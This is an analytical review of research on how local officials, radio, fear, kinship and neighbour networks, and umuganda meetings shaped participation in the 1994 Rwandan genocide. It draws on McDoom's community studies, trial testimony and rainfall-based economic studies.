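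McDoom instead writes that Habineza made up his mind on 17 April, when the interim president visited Maraba and the radio announced the prefect's dismissal, and that the massacre began immediately. In this account, the killing followed a change in leadership. But Sindikubwabo said on 19 April that he had been in Maraba the day before, which supports Human Rights Watch's chronology. Habineza had therefore turned against the Tutsi before the president came, and while Habyalimana was still in office. The men around the church had originally planned to attack at seven in the evening on 17 April, an hour before the news bulletin that announced the dismissal.

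In the cell that McDoom studied, residents put up roadblocks and formed attack groups on 19 April. Their main leader was a former soldier who headed the local branch of MDR-Power, the extremist wing of the largest opposition party, the Mouvement Démocratique Républicain (MDR). They did not follow the conseiller, who had joined the burgomaster in appealing for calm, or the responsable, whom party politics had pushed aside since 1991. Until the RPF arrived in early July, the former soldier's groups met almost every morning to hunt for people in hiding. Of the cell's 84 Tutsi, 58 died, most at Simbi.

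### Shyanda: the late start

Shyanda's burgomaster, Théophile Shyirambere, held out for longer. In the cell McDoom studied, Hutu and Tutsi patrolled together at night while houses burned on the surrounding hills, and at first nobody was sure who was burning them. After the ceremony of 19 April, Sindikubwabo took his message to Shyanda too. According to Human Rights Watch, he and Callixte Kalimanzira, of the interior ministry, allegedly warned Shyirambere that he might lose his post and that his life could then be in danger. The new prefect also summoned Shyirambere to a meeting in Butare town, but McDoom could not establish what was said there.

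On 22 and 23 April, after Shyirambere had returned, two of his assistants and a veterinarian led villagers in looting and burning Tutsi homes in nearby sectors. On the morning of 24 April they drove into the sector in a commune vehicle and demanded to know where the Tutsi were. They told the crowd not to eat the cows until the work was done. A local butcher, known for years as an extremist, gathered some men and searched the Tutsi houses, but the families had spent the night hiding in the sorghum fields. The next morning the men met at a bar at seven o'clock, as the butcher had ordered, and set out to find them. Nearly all the 41 Tutsi who died inside the cell died that day.

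These dates are probably accurate only to within a day or so. A survivor told McDoom that on "Friday April 24th" a boy came back from the market saying the president wanted all Tutsi killed, and that most of her husband's family died two days later. But 24 April 1994 was a Sunday. If she remembered the weekdays correctly, the boy brought the news on 22 April and the killing was on the 24th, a day earlier than in McDoom's account. Either way, the killing came a few days after the new prefect took office.

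The cell's officials tried but failed to stop the violence. When the responsable asked a group of men why they were going to kill and loot at one house, they said his leniency would sabotage their programme, and their leader told him he was no longer the responsable. The conseiller later killed himself.

The delay did not save many lives. Shyanda lost 61 of its 72 Tutsi, about 85 per cent, compared with 69 per cent in Maraba, where the killing began earlier. By the time the attacks reached Shyanda, residents of the surrounding cells were already patrolling their boundaries, and the Tutsi had nowhere to flee. According to the survivor, the conseiller had also told the Tutsi not to run, and they trusted him.

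### Taba: a burgomaster on trial

Akayesu belonged to the MDR and governed Taba, in Gitarama prefecture, between Butare and Kigali. Witnesses for both sides at his trial agreed that he protected Tutsi at first. He called residents to the edges of the commune to keep out the Interahamwe. He testified that in one clash, militiamen fired on refugees from Kigali, and his police then killed three of the militiamen and he confiscated their vehicle.

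On 18 April the interim prime minister, Jean Kambanda, met the burgomasters of Gitarama at Murambi. Akayesu complained about security and, by his own account, asked for gendarmes. The prefect of Gitarama testified that Kambanda read from a prepared speech instead of answering such complaints directly, and threatened to dismiss the burgomasters who had raised them.

That night Interahamwe killed a teacher in Taba, and residents caught and killed a young militiaman they held responsible. Early the next morning a crowd gathered around the militiaman's body. Akayesu, with armed Interahamwe beside him, told the crowd to put aside their party differences and eliminate their one enemy, the accomplices of the RPF. The judges found that listeners took this to mean the Tutsi, and that Akayesu knew they would. Several witnesses recalled the crowd's shock that he had befriended the militia. Killing spread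 through most of the commune that day, and at least 2,000 Tutsi in Taba were dead by the end of June.

Of the six communities, the sequence of events is clearest in Taba, where the burgomaster publicly changed sides and mass killing began within hours. The judges concluded that his speech had helped cause the killing. One elderly farmer testified that the killings would not have started then without the meeting where the burgomaster spoke, even though the Interahamwe were more powerful than he was.

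Akayesu's lawyers argued that the Interahamwe held the real power and that he could do nothing, but the judges rejected this claim, according to the ICTR's summary. His witnesses said he had ten communal policemen against more than a hundred militiamen. The prefect testified that the militia had already driven Akayesu out of Taba for a time before the meeting at Murambi. The judges found that after 18 April he never tried to prevent the massacres, so they did not have to decide whether he could have. The verdict therefore leaves open how many people would have died if he had gone on resisting and the Interahamwe had killed or replaced him.

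Callixte Ndagijimana, the burgomaster of Mugina in the same prefecture, did not give in. The New Times' *Kwibuka26*, an article for the 26th commemoration of the genocide, describes how he supported the Tutsi who had taken refuge at Mugina's parish church. The prefect of Gitarama told the judges that Ndagijimana, who had also complained at Murambi, was killed shortly afterwards.

### Giti: the disputed exception

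For years, Giti, in the north-eastern prefecture of Byumba, was reputed to be the only commune under government control where no genocide took place. France Génocide Tutsi's *Commune : Giti*, an entry in an online database, credits the burgomaster, Édouard Sebushumba, with preventing the massacres. In the usual account, he organized residents to protect Tutsi and drove off attackers from neighbouring communes until the RPF arrived.

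Giti may have escaped the genocide because its burgomaster, Sebushumba, refused to join it, or because the RPF arrived before anyone could break his resistance, so it matters how long he held out. Akayesu held out until 18 April, Habineza until about 15 April and Shyirambere until after 19 April. If the RPF reached Giti within two weeks of the president's death, Sebushumba resisted no longer than men who later took part in the genocide or let their assistants organize it.

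Survivors reject the claim that Giti was free of genocide. KT Press' *Komini Giti* (2025) reports that Emelite Nyirarukundo, district coordinator of the survivors' association Ibuka, said in 2013 that many Tutsi had been killed in Giti, though perhaps on a smaller scale than elsewhere. Gacaca courts had sat there, and the authorities had taken down a billboard describing Giti as free of genocide. More recently, survivors have accused Sebushumba of enabling the killings or deliberately ignoring them. Some say that people used his official vehicle to abduct Tutsi who were later killed, although they do not claim that he was present.

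KT Press gives no number of victims and does not date most of the deaths, and the accusations against Sebushumba are untested. Still, widows, orphans and gacaca trials are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody died. Giti may have had fewer killings than its neighbours, which would still need explaining, but the evidence is too uncertain to prove that one determined burgomaster could keep a commune safe.

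### What followed when officials changed sides

| Community | Position of officials | Start of killing | Tutsi killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nkuli (cell) | Conseiller led the attacks | 7 April 1994 | 53 of 60 |
| Kinigi (cell) | Burgomaster persecuted Tutsi from 1990 | January 1991 | 8 of 35 |
| Maraba (cell) | Burgomaster resisted until about 15 April | 18 April at Simbi, 19 April in the cell | 58 of 84 |
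| Shyanda (cell) | Burgomaster resisted until after 19 April | 24 or 25 April | 61 of 72 |
| Taba (commune) | Burgomaster resisted until 18 April | 19 April | At least 2,000 |
| Giti (commune) | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |

In Maraba, Shyanda and Taba, mass killing began within hours or days of the burgomaster's change of position. McDoom argues that the commune was the decisive level. People in the southern cells had stopped taking much notice of the conseiller and the responsable, but they still regarded the burgomaster as a legitimate authority and knew little of the pressure he was under. He or his assistants mainly gave permission for the killing, and men with no state office, such as the butcher, could then recruit people and organize it openly.

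Burgomasters may instead have changed sides because they could see the killers were winning. Habineza gave in after raiders had broken through, and Akayesu after the militia had threatened him and the prime minister had refused to help. If so, the change was partly a result of the violence. It may still have made matters much worse, but the dates cannot show by how much.

McDoom's later research also complicates his first account. In *Social networks and close quarters* (LSE, 2021), he says that violence began early even in some areas where the local authorities opposed it, and that in some places it began before extremists took over the government three days after the president's death. He takes this as a sign of pressure from below. In Nkuli, the attacks also began before the takeover, on 7 April, but the conseiller led them, so it is not an example of residents acting against their officials.

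The two findings are compatible if a minority of extremists could start killing without official approval but needed it to draw in large numbers of people. *The path to genocide in Rwanda* (McDoom, 2020) compares communities where the violence came early with others where it came late. *Review* (Moeller, 2023) quotes the book's conclusion that killing "only became nationwide after the centre fell to extremists". By then the government could replace any official who resisted.

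None of McDoom's communities had a burgomaster who kept resisting and stayed in office. He acknowledges this, and thinks the government would have removed or killed such a man, as it did Habyalimana. He is probably right, given what happened in Mugina. If so, a local official in most of Rwanda could, at considerable risk to himself, decide when the killing began, but perhaps not whether it did.

### The war and the raiders

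The RPF's advance cannot explain the timing of the massacres in Butare. Its troops did not reach Maraba or Shyanda until early July, more than two months later. People there feared the war in April, but they had also feared it in March, when nobody was killing Tutsi in either cell.

Attackers from outside are a more serious rival explanation. Violence in Butare spread roughly from west to east, starting in the communes that bordered Gikongoro, and Shyanda was the most remote of McDoom's four cells. Violence would have reached Shyanda last whether the killing depended on raiders moving from hill to hill or on burgomasters changing sides, but in Maraba the raiders clearly came first.

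In Mbazi, next to Maraba, the burgomaster, Antoine Sibomana, organized Hutu and Tutsi to fight off attackers from Maraba, according to Human Rights Watch. The defenders killed several attackers in one clash. Sibomana also jailed residents, including his own brother, who had attacked Tutsi. The raids alone did not end Mbazi's resistance. After the security meeting of 20 April, Sibomana and the public prosecutor released the prisoners, and large-scale attacks began on 25 April. In Ntyazo, in the north-east, Hutu and Tutsi also held off attackers for ten days.

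These cases suggest that a commune could resist civilian raiders as long as its officials organized the defence. Soldiers were harder to resist because the burgomasters had no force that could match them. Soldiers directed the massacre at Simbi and helped carry out the one in Nkuli. The six histories cannot show how much of the killing visiting militias caused on average, which Thorsten Rogall tries to measure in his work on rainfall.

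### Where radio came in

McDoom writes that Maraba's burgomaster, Habineza, committed himself to the genocide "by radio" on the evening of 17 April, which suggests that he announced it on air. This is probably a mistake. Later in the same paper, McDoom says that the prefect's dismissal was announced on the radio. Human Rights Watch gives the time of that bulletin but reports no broadcast by Habineza, who had already changed sides by then.

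The dismissal still illustrates how radio worked in these sequences. Someone cut the long-distance telephone lines on the night of 12 April, after which officials in Butare could communicate with the capital only by short telegrams and learned much of their news from the radio. They could no longer ring like-minded colleagues to check whether what they heard was true. When a bulletin announced that the government had sacked the prefect, every burgomaster learned that the same might happen to him. On 21 April, the day before attacks began in most of the remaining communes, Radio Rwanda broadcast speeches from the new prefect's installation. In one, Joseph Kanyabashi, the burgomaster of the commune that included Butare town and until then a defender of the Tutsi, promised the government his support.

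On 16 April Habyalimana and the prefect of Gikongoro issued a joint statement urging people to listen critically to every radio station. That evening Radio Rwanda said that Tutsi waiting to cross into Burundi were gathering to open a new front in the war, and appealed to the population to help restore order.

All of these broadcasts were on the state station, which most accounts treat as milder than RTLM. RTLM also warned of infiltrators among the refugees, but no official in these histories is known to have changed sides because of it. If radio mattered mainly because burgomasters learned from it who was in charge, Yanagizawa-Drott's comparisons within communes would not measure that effect. In Shyanda, the survivor McDoom interviewed heard of the president's wishes from a boy who had been to the market.

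### Did Rwandans kill out of obedience?

Some scholars have argued that people joined in so quickly because Rwanda had a tradition of obeying authority. McDoom cites the historian Gérard Prunier's *The Rwanda Crisis* (1995) and a 1999 article by the political scientist Helen Hintjens as examples. In its strongest form, the argument is that poorly educated farmers had grown up in a culture of obedience and killed because the authorities told them to.

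Testimony at the trial of Akayesu gives some support to this view. Witnesses called the burgomaster the "parent" of the commune. One said people would normally follow his orders even if they were illegal or wrong, and another said they could not disobey him. These witnesses were describing a man on trial for giving such orders, so they may have overstated his power. A former burgomaster testified more cautiously that obedience could depend on the official's popularity.

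Events in Taba before the genocide suggest the same. In 1992 supporters of the MDR, which Akayesu led locally, tried to force their way into the communal office because they wanted his predecessor as burgomaster removed. In other communes, party militias drove burgomasters out. People who had recently driven out a burgomaster, or tried to, were not in the habit of obeying whoever held the post.

During the genocide many Rwandans also ignored orders to leave the Tutsi alone. Maraba's conseiller appealed for calm and Shyanda's responsable tried to stop the looting, without success. Prunier or Hintjens could reply that people who disregarded these officials were obeying a higher authority, the interim president. That would explain Shyanda, where the local officials themselves said that the "high authorities" were more powerful. It is less convincing for Maraba, where the groups hunted Tutsi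 for more than two months without officials directing them. A member of Maraba's gacaca committee recalled that a raid drew more people if the victim was rich. More than twenty joined the attack on a man who owned many cows.

McDoom surveyed 296 people in Butare and Ruhengeri, including both prisoners and people who had not been accused of any crime. When asked why they had gone on night patrols or guarded roadblocks, 57 per cent said it was the law or an obligation. When asked why other people had joined attack groups, only 19 per cent gave that reason, and 40 per cent said those people wanted loot. He concludes that people present their own conduct as compelled and other people's as self-interested. That is plausible, but the two questions were about different activities. Patrols were compulsory in many places, so the same person could have patrolled out of obligation and also joined an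 attack for loot.

Respondents in the south put more weight on orders than those in the north did. Among respondents who thought people had felt justified in what they did, a quarter of southerners said the reason was that it was the law or that the authorities had ordered it, compared with 4 per cent of northerners. Northerners more often said that the Tutsi were the enemy. The difference fits the local histories, because the authorities in the south had to reverse their position before the killing could spread.

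Some of what looked like obedience may have been fear of punishment. McDoom found that people who refused to take part were usually fined or had their property looted. He found no one who had been killed for refusing or for hiding Tutsi, although many believed they might be. Human Rights Watch did find such a case in Maraba. After 17 April, gendarmes came upon a crowd looting Tutsi homes and killed a man named Hategeka because he was pillaging and would not kill. The rest of the crowd then murdered a man, a woman and her seven children who were trying to escape.

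## Fear of the war and pressure from neighbours: the McDoom studies

In April 1994 many Hutu in Rwanda feared the RPF as well as punishment. Several scholars who interviewed them think fear of the RPF explains much of what they did, but Hutu who stayed at home were frightened too. McDoom published three studies on the subject between 2012 and 2014. One examines how the war turned Hutu opinion against Tutsi in general. The other two compare men in a single sector who killed with men there who did not, and find that the killers were more likely to live near other killers or be related to them.

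### How the war hardened opinion

In *The Psychology of Threat in Intergroup Conflict*, McDoom argues that people respond to a threat from another group in four ways: they start to see the conflict as one between groups, think worse of the other group, stop distinguishing between its members, and demand loyalty from their own side. He calls the combined result polarization and treats it separately from violence, because people can hold hostile views for years without attacking anyone.

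If the theory is right, all four changes should have been strongest when and where the threat was greatest. McDoom compared the war before 6 April 1994 with the months that followed, and the north, near the front, with the south. He used his survey in Ruhengeri and Butare, longer interviews in the four cells, and RTLM transcripts from 16 days before the genocide and 39 days during it. He listed words that would indicate each change, counted them in the transcripts, and checked the context of each one.

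Before the genocide, announcers tended to call the enemy "RPF" or "rebels". After it began, they used these terms less often and *inkotanyi* and *inyenzi* more often. References to Tutsi rule before the Hutu revolution more than doubled. On 22 April, for example, the Hutu Power politician Froduald Karamira told listeners that the rebels were fighting to recover the power they had held in 1959. The evidence that announcers stopped distinguishing *inyenzi* from Tutsi in general is mixed, because they equated the two more often but also separated them more often.

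RTLM enforced loyalty by accusing other Hutu of helping the enemy. These accusations became far more common, while appeals for unity did not increase significantly. On 14 June the announcer Valérie Bemeriki said that the worst kind of *inyenzi* was a Hutu who urged other Hutu to flee before the rebels arrived.

The survey is consistent with this. When McDoom asked what had changed locally after the 1990 invasion, 49 per cent of respondents mentioned distrust or hostility between Hutu and Tutsi. For the period after the president's death, 67 per cent did. A Hutu shopkeeper in the north recalled that people there thought their Tutsi neighbours must have known the RPF was coming and, since they had warned nobody, must be the enemy.

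In the south, far from the fighting, most people learned about the war second-hand. Véronique, a Hutu woman with a Tutsi husband, remembered that in 1990 people who had radios were afraid, while those without were not concerned. RTLM did not yet exist, so ordinary war news on other stations was apparently enough to frighten people.

These findings fit the theory, but more than the threat changed on 6 April. Hardliners also took over the government, and RTLM began to speak for it. Word counts cannot show whether announcers used harsher language because they were frightened, as McDoom suggests, or because their employers wanted Tutsi dead. The survey has a similar weakness, because respondents were looking back from 2003, after the genocide itself had divided Hutu from Tutsi. McDoom acknowledges that violence can cause polarization as well as result from it.

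### Many people who shared these views did not kill

McDoom asked respondents whom people had considered the enemy during the genocide. About 71 per cent said all Tutsi, and another 21 per cent said all Tutsi and some others, such as Hutu collaborators. Yet nearly two thirds of the Hutu he surveyed had committed no violence.

That proportion is not an estimate for Rwanda as a whole, because McDoom deliberately chose 104 perpetrators and 190 other people. Still, fewer than one respondent in ten gave a different answer, so the great majority of those who had not killed must also have said that people saw all Tutsi as the enemy. Some may have been describing their neighbours' opinions rather than their own. But a belief this widespread can hardly explain why some men killed when their neighbours did not.

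Fear also does not explain well where civilians took part. It was strongest in the north, yet a far larger share of Hutu men were accused of violence in McDoom's southern cells, though this is partly because soldiers did much of the killing in the north. In one southern community, a man named Leopold recalled that everyone was afraid when smoke first rose from the neighbouring prefecture. Once Hutu residents learned that the burning houses belonged to Tutsi, they knew the attackers were not coming for them and became less afraid. The looting and killing came after that.

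In *The Rationality of Fear*, a 1999 essay that McDoom summarizes, the political scientists Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast treated fear more as a matter of calculation. They argued that Hutu leaders who were about to lose power turned to genocide as an extreme gamble. It would destroy the RPF's supposed base of support and make the Hutu who had been drawn into the killing fear Tutsi revenge. On this account, ordinary Hutu took part because they feared punishment if they refused and did not know how a Tutsi-led government would treat them.

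Fear of an RPF victory explains why the leaders wanted so many participants better than it explains who joined. A farmer could not prevent that victory by killing his neighbour, and he would have had more to fear from the RPF afterwards. Fear of punishment is a better reason for an individual to join, but only if someone nearby would notice that he had stayed at home.

### A map of one sector

McDoom (2013), in *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?*, mapped the homes of all 3,426 residents of Tare, a sector of Maraba commune. The first attack by Tare's killers, on 19 April, failed. A security meeting took place the next day, followed by further attacks on Tutsi who had taken refuge in a church and a monastery. The genocide killed 136 of Tare's 215 Tutsi.

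In 2009 two research assistants worked through the gacaca court's list of residents, asking people where each home had stood in April 1994 and recording the location. McDoom counted as participants people who had joined at least one group that killed someone, and he measured this in two ways. The first counted 188 suspects, 22 per cent of adult Hutu men, who were named on both the official list and a list made by confessed prisoners. The second counted the 91 men, about 11 per cent, whom gacaca courts had convicted.

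To measure the influence of neighbours, McDoom calculated what share of the other people living within various distances of each person's home were participants. He then estimated how a higher share changed the odds that the person had taken part, adjusting for age, sex, household size, population density, mixed marriages and features of the land that he used as a rough guide to wealth.

| Distance from home | Rise in odds of being a suspect | Rise in odds of being a convict |
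|---|---|---|
| Within 100 metres | 3% | 4% (weak evidence) |
| Within 200 metres | 11% | 20% |
| Within 300 metres | 10% | 2% (not significant) |

Each figure is for a one-percentage-point increase in the share of participants in the circle. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20 per cent rise in the odds would take a man's chance of being a convict from about 11 to 13 per cent.

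McDoom writes that the effect tapers off with distance, as one would expect if people influence those they meet most often, but his estimate is larger at 200 metres than at 100. The difference remains after converting percentage points, which represent more people in a larger circle, into numbers of people. Using the average population of the circles, one additional convict raised the odds by roughly 14 per cent within 100 metres and 25 per cent within 200. A few isolated homes may have influenced the result, because at least one convict had only other convicts living within 200 metres.

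McDoom's statistical results concern the proportion of a man's neighbours who participated. In his interview with LSE, he said that people who lived within 300 metres of a killer were more likely to be involved. But simply having a killer nearby cannot have made much difference in Tare, where a circle of that radius contained about six convicts on average.

The estimated effect of the household is much larger. Each additional percentage point in the share of a man's other household members who participated raised his own odds of participating by 21 to 25 per cent. At that rate, one participant among five other household members would multiply a man's odds by at least 45, which is hard to believe.

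The published averages raise further doubts. Other killers made up only 0.56 per cent of a convict's household on average, which implies that no more than about five convicts lived with another convict. The average for everyone else was 0.06 per cent, which seems impossibly low because hundreds of wives, children and other relatives must have lived with a convict. Either the figures contain an error or the variable does not measure quite what McDoom describes. His later survey of family ties is better evidence that relatives mattered.

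### Fathers and organizers

The convicts in Tare were 34 years old on average, and the age groups most likely to take part were 25 to 34 and 35 to 44. Heads of household had about six or seven times the odds of participating. Rwandan men married at 27 on average, so McDoom concludes that many participants had wives and children. This contradicts the common theory that collective violence mainly attracts young men with few responsibilities. McDoom suggests that state-supported violence may attract a different kind of man than violence against the state.

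The way officials recruited may be a simpler explanation for the prominence of household heads. If officials went from house to house and expected each household to provide a man, its head was the obvious person to send. Human Rights Watch found this kind of recruitment for patrols and roadblocks, and Straus explained the ages of the prisoners in his study the same way. The prominence of household heads could therefore be a sign of official organization, even though McDoom's study emphasizes the influence of neighbours.

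To test the influence of authority directly, McDoom measured the distance from each man's home to the home of the nearest person who had planned or led an attack. Convicts lived 170 metres away on average, and other residents 220 metres. After adjustments, the difference was statistically significant in only one of the six main versions of the analysis, and he treats it cautiously.

Officials may still have had considerable influence despite the weak result, because comparing residents of one sector misses any influence that affected all of them. Someone who calls a security meeting can reach people throughout the sector, not just those next door, and a burgomaster's orders apply to the whole commune.

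McDoom also tested whether living among Tutsi made Hutu less likely to take part, and found no such effect. Relations in Tare had been good before the genocide, with 38 mixed marriages, but having Tutsi neighbours apparently did little to counter the influence of other Hutu.

### Relatives counted more than friends

Living near someone is only a rough guide to knowing them, so McDoom next asked men from Tare about their relationships before the genocide. *It's Who You Know* (McDoom 2011), a draft of the article he published in 2014, compares 37 convicted participants with 79 men who had not taken part. McDoom read each man the same list of 30 residents, half of them participants, and asked which ones the man knew and how. As a check, he also asked the men to name their own contacts.

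The participants had ties to about 20 of the 30 people on the list, while the other men had ties to 13. The participants had ties to 11 participants on average, compared with six for the other men. Each additional tie to a participant raised a man's odds of taking part by 25 per cent. Ties to non-participants made no significant difference.

| Tie to a participant on the list | Change in the odds of being a convict |
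|---|---|
| Parent, child or sibling | About doubled |
| More distant relative | 53% higher |
| Economic tie, such as work, land or cattle | 85% higher |
| Friend | No significant effect |
| Neighbour | No significant effect |
| Member of the same party | No significant effect |
| Member of the same church | No significant effect |

When the men named their own contacts, family ties still mattered, but the economic effect was no longer significant and there was only weak evidence that friends mattered. In the version published in 2014, ties between neighbours also predicted participation. The result for relatives is therefore the most dependable. Families could also hold men back, since each blood relative on the list who had not taken part lowered a man's odds of participating by 43 per cent.

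McDoom tried to find out whether men were responding to pressure from equals or to authority. He classed ties between siblings, friends and workmates of the same rank as equal, and ties between parents and children or employers and workers as unequal. Unequal ties appeared to have the larger effect in the data from the list of 30 names, but only equal ties mattered when men named their own contacts. He reached no firm conclusion. His coding also had no category for a man's relationship with a state official, so even a clear result would have shown little about the power of the conseiller or the responsable.

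Tare had seven principal organizers, most of them older, richer and better educated than the average participant. They were linked mainly by friendship and party membership, while family ties mattered more among ordinary participants. Their leader headed the MDR in the commune and had been a police commissioner and an army officer. Of the 116 men in the survey, 47 named him as the person people had listened to most. He had few personal ties to the residents on McDoom's list, so his influence probably came from his status and reputation. The former soldier who led the attack groups in McDoom's Maraba cell also owed his position to the party and not to a state office.

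### The same man, alone and in a group

The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 82 Rwandans. In her book *Killing Neighbors* (2009), she compared a northern commune that had already experienced the war with a central one that had not. She focused on "joiners", the many participants who went along with others but did not organize the violence. Perpetrator Studies Network's *Fujii, Lee Ann. Killing Neighbors* (2017) summarizes her argument that ethnic hatred and fear do not adequately explain their actions. Leaders recruited through family and friends, and killing in large groups gave participants a shared identity.

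Fujii traced these local ties to everyday contact such as visiting, gossiping, drinking beer and working together at umuganda. McDoom comments that she rejects fear as an explanation for why particular people killed, not for why the violence began. They largely agree on why particular people killed, since his explanation also relies on social ties.

Fujii's joiners gave different reasons for joining. Scoop's *Rwanda: How Does Brother Kill Brother?* (2005) reports her account of two of them. One, whom she called Stephan, had no interest in politics and ended up in a group. Another, Eduard, said that radio broadcasts and speeches by people in authority had compelled him to join, and Fujii thought he had believed what he heard. The broadcasts and speeches seem to have reinforced each other for a man like Eduard.

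In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide*, Luft (2015) criticizes the usual division of people into perpetrators, victims and bystanders, because the same man could kill one day, refuse the next and save someone later. She analysed 31 interviews from books by Straus, Hatzfeld and Fujii, and compared them with human rights reports and trial records.

One of Fujii's interviewees, Olivier, was by her description a willing killer. But when he met a neighbour's boy trying to escape, Olivier pointed him towards a safe path. He explained that he had been alone, and that in a large group, anyone who suggested sparing a victim would be told to kill the person himself.

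Other men killed to save someone. One of Straus's prisoners asked his conseiller to spare his Tutsi parents-in-law and was then put at the front of an attack. Another said the authorities would leave people's friends alone only if those people killed others on a list. In both cases officials used a man's ties to Tutsi to recruit him.

Some men could pay to avoid taking part. Killers whom Hatzfeld interviewed said the fine for staying away was usually 2,000 francs, about $10. Fréderic, a wealthy man whom Fujii interviewed, paid a local organizer 7,000 francs to leave him alone. Poor farmers could not keep paying. This helps explain how a punishment short of death could push people into the attacks, and why men with the same objections might behave differently.

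Luft also argues that killing changed the killers. Jean-Baptiste, who had a Tutsi wife, said that a crowd made him strike a man to prove his loyalty and save her life. He jumped back when he saw the blood. He said that he and the others later got used to killing and no longer needed orders or fines. This may partly answer Straus's puzzle about why men who first joined under pressure went out again on other days. It also complicates the argument that RTLM made killing possible by teaching listeners to see Tutsi as less than human, because some of these men seem to have come to see them that way only after they had killed.

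Luft's 31 cases show that behaviour could change, but not how often it did. The men had good reason to emphasize their reluctance and the people they had saved. Luft also discarded statements that differed greatly from other testimony or from the official reports, which may have made the patterns look more consistent than they were. Her comparison of Butare with Giti is less convincing because it relies partly on the Giti burgomaster's account of how he prevented mass killings, which survivors dispute.

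### Influence, similarity or accusation

Killers could have lived near each other without influencing each other. Neighbours often have similar incomes and land, and either might have made them more willing to join. *Local Economic Conditions and Participation in the Rwandan Genocide* links higher participation to higher unemployment and more education among Hutu. McDoom had no direct measure of income or employment in Tare, so he used the height and steepness of the land and its distance from the market centre. These measures may miss large differences between households.

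McDoom replies that Rwandans rarely chose their neighbours. Sons usually inherited land and built their homes close to their parents, so violent men are unlikely to have moved to live together. This answers one version of the objection well, but it also means that many neighbours were relatives with the same upbringing, the same shortage of land and perhaps the same quarrels.

The survey of ties provides a better test. It found that relatives predicted participation better than friends and other freely chosen contacts did. If similar men had simply sought each other out, the chosen contacts should have predicted it at least as well. Olivier's story also counts against the idea that only character or poverty mattered, because his character and income were the same whether he was alone or in a group. Neither piece of evidence rules out the effect of shared circumstances within families, but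 together they make it likely that people influenced each other to some extent.

A more difficult problem is that well-connected men may have been more likely to be accused, even if they were no more likely to kill. Men who attacked together could name each other in court, while someone with few acquaintances might have escaped notice. McDoom required suspects to appear on two lists, which offers some protection against a single false accusation. But one of those lists came from confessed prisoners, who were most likely to name men they knew.

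The way the interviews were conducted may have added to the difference between prisoners and free men. McDoom questioned the prisoners himself, while a team of Rwandan interviewers questioned the free men. Prisoners from Tare had had years to get to know each other and might have exaggerated how close they were in 1994. Free men had reason to play down their ties to convicted killers. These problems are less serious for relatives, because people are unlikely to misremember when a family tie began. This is another reason to trust the family result more than the result for overall network size.

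Even if the ties and the convictions are accurate, the studies do not record who joined first. When two brothers both killed, each counts as a possible influence on the other, although one may have recruited the other or both may have followed the same leader. If an official or a militia had gone from house to house and collected brothers and neighbours on the same morning, the resulting map would look much like one in which the neighbours had persuaded each other.

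## Communal work meetings and visiting militias: two studies that use rainfall

Two teams of economists used rainfall to separate the influence of organizers from that of neighbours. This method requires something that made it harder for organizers to meet villagers in person but had nothing to do with the villagers themselves. Heavy rain on a Saturday disrupted the communal work meetings that officials ran before the genocide, and rain on dirt tracks in 1994 made it harder to drive armed men to a village.

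*Preparing for genocide* (Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues, 2020) found that fewer civilians took part in the violence in places where rain had probably cancelled more of the communal work meetings held before the genocide. *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide* (Rogall, 2021) estimated that each additional member of an armed group led 7.3 more civilians to take part. Rogall worked on both studies, and both use the same gacaca prosecution data as Yanagizawa-Drott's study of radio.

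### What officials used umuganda for

Umuganda began before colonial rule as a social obligation, and the Belgians used it to organize compulsory labour. Habyarimana's government revived it in 1974 and presented it as a tradition. On Saturdays the residents of each cell dug ditches to control erosion, repaired roads or put up buildings. The state planned the work centrally, and local leaders supervised it.

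Before or after the communal work, known as umuganda, officials held a meeting at which they promoted the ruling party and pro-Hutu ideas. In a 2016 presentation of their study, Bonnier and colleagues say that these meetings became clearly political in the early 1990s. Officials kept using umuganda during the genocide. According to Human Rights Watch, officials summoned residents to dig mass graves and throw bodies into pits, latrines, rivers and lakes.

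Years of Saturday communal work meetings (umuganda) could have prepared people for violence in several ways. Residents heard propaganda from an official they knew. They got used to turning out when he called, and he learned how to assemble them. They also spent time with the neighbours who might later ask them to join an attack, which is why Fujii counted umuganda among the everyday contacts that connected killers to one another.

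### Rainy Saturdays

Nobody recorded who attended umuganda, the communal work meetings, or how many took place. Bonnier and colleagues instead counted the Saturdays with more than 10 millimetres of rain between October 1990, when the RPF invaded, and March 1994. They assumed that rain this heavy kept people at home or led officials to cancel the meetings. The average sector had 18 such Saturdays out of roughly 180.

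They then compared sectors in the same commune, measuring participation by Category 2 prosecutions as a percentage of the Hutu population. Each additional Saturday of heavy rain was associated with a participation rate 0.32 percentage points lower. The average rate was 7.7 per cent, so one wet Saturday reduced participation by about 4 per cent, with a margin of error from about 1 to 7 per cent. For a one-standard-deviation difference, about four Saturdays, the reduction is 16 per cent in the 2016 revision of the working paper and 17 per cent in the published article.

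Rain can affect violence in many other ways, such as by changing harvests or spreading malaria. But rain affects crops the same way on any day of the week, and heavy rain on the other six days had no detectable effect on later violence. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study, though it still assumes that Saturday rain influenced violence only through umuganda. If people also used Saturdays for party rallies or drinking with friends, rain would have disrupted those too. Bonnier and colleagues found no similarly robust effect for Sundays, when many Rwandans went to church, or for public holidays, so a general drop in socializing is unlikely to explain the result. Party rallies would be harder to rule out if they usually took place on Saturdays.

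The size of the effect is less believable than its direction. At 0.32 percentage points per Saturday, another 24 rainy Saturdays would have reduced participation in the average sector to zero, even with about 140 dry Saturdays remaining. The relationship therefore cannot be a straight line, and Bonnier and colleagues warn against using it to estimate participation without any meetings. They apply it only up to the 32 rainy Saturdays recorded in the wettest places in their sample, where they estimate a reduction of about half.

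The rainfall data are also coarse. They combine satellite images with weather station readings in squares about 11 kilometres wide, and about 220 squares cover the country. Many neighbouring sectors therefore have nearly the same recorded rainfall, and comparisons within a commune depend on places where two squares meet. A daily total does not show whether rain fell during the work or that night. Such errors would probably make a real effect look smaller, but they make the exact figure hard to trust.

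The reduction in participation came entirely from areas that pro-Hutu parties controlled. In areas under opposition parties, more meetings seemed to go with less participation in the genocide. Bonnier and colleagues call this second finding suggestive, and think opposition officials may have used the meetings to overcome hatred.

If the finding is right, the effect of umuganda depended on the purpose for which the local official used it. Greater obedience or closer ties between neighbours could not alone explain the result, since umuganda should have produced both under any party. However, the parties did not control areas at random. The north, which was the president's political base and close to the war, differed from the south in many ways besides who ran the meetings.

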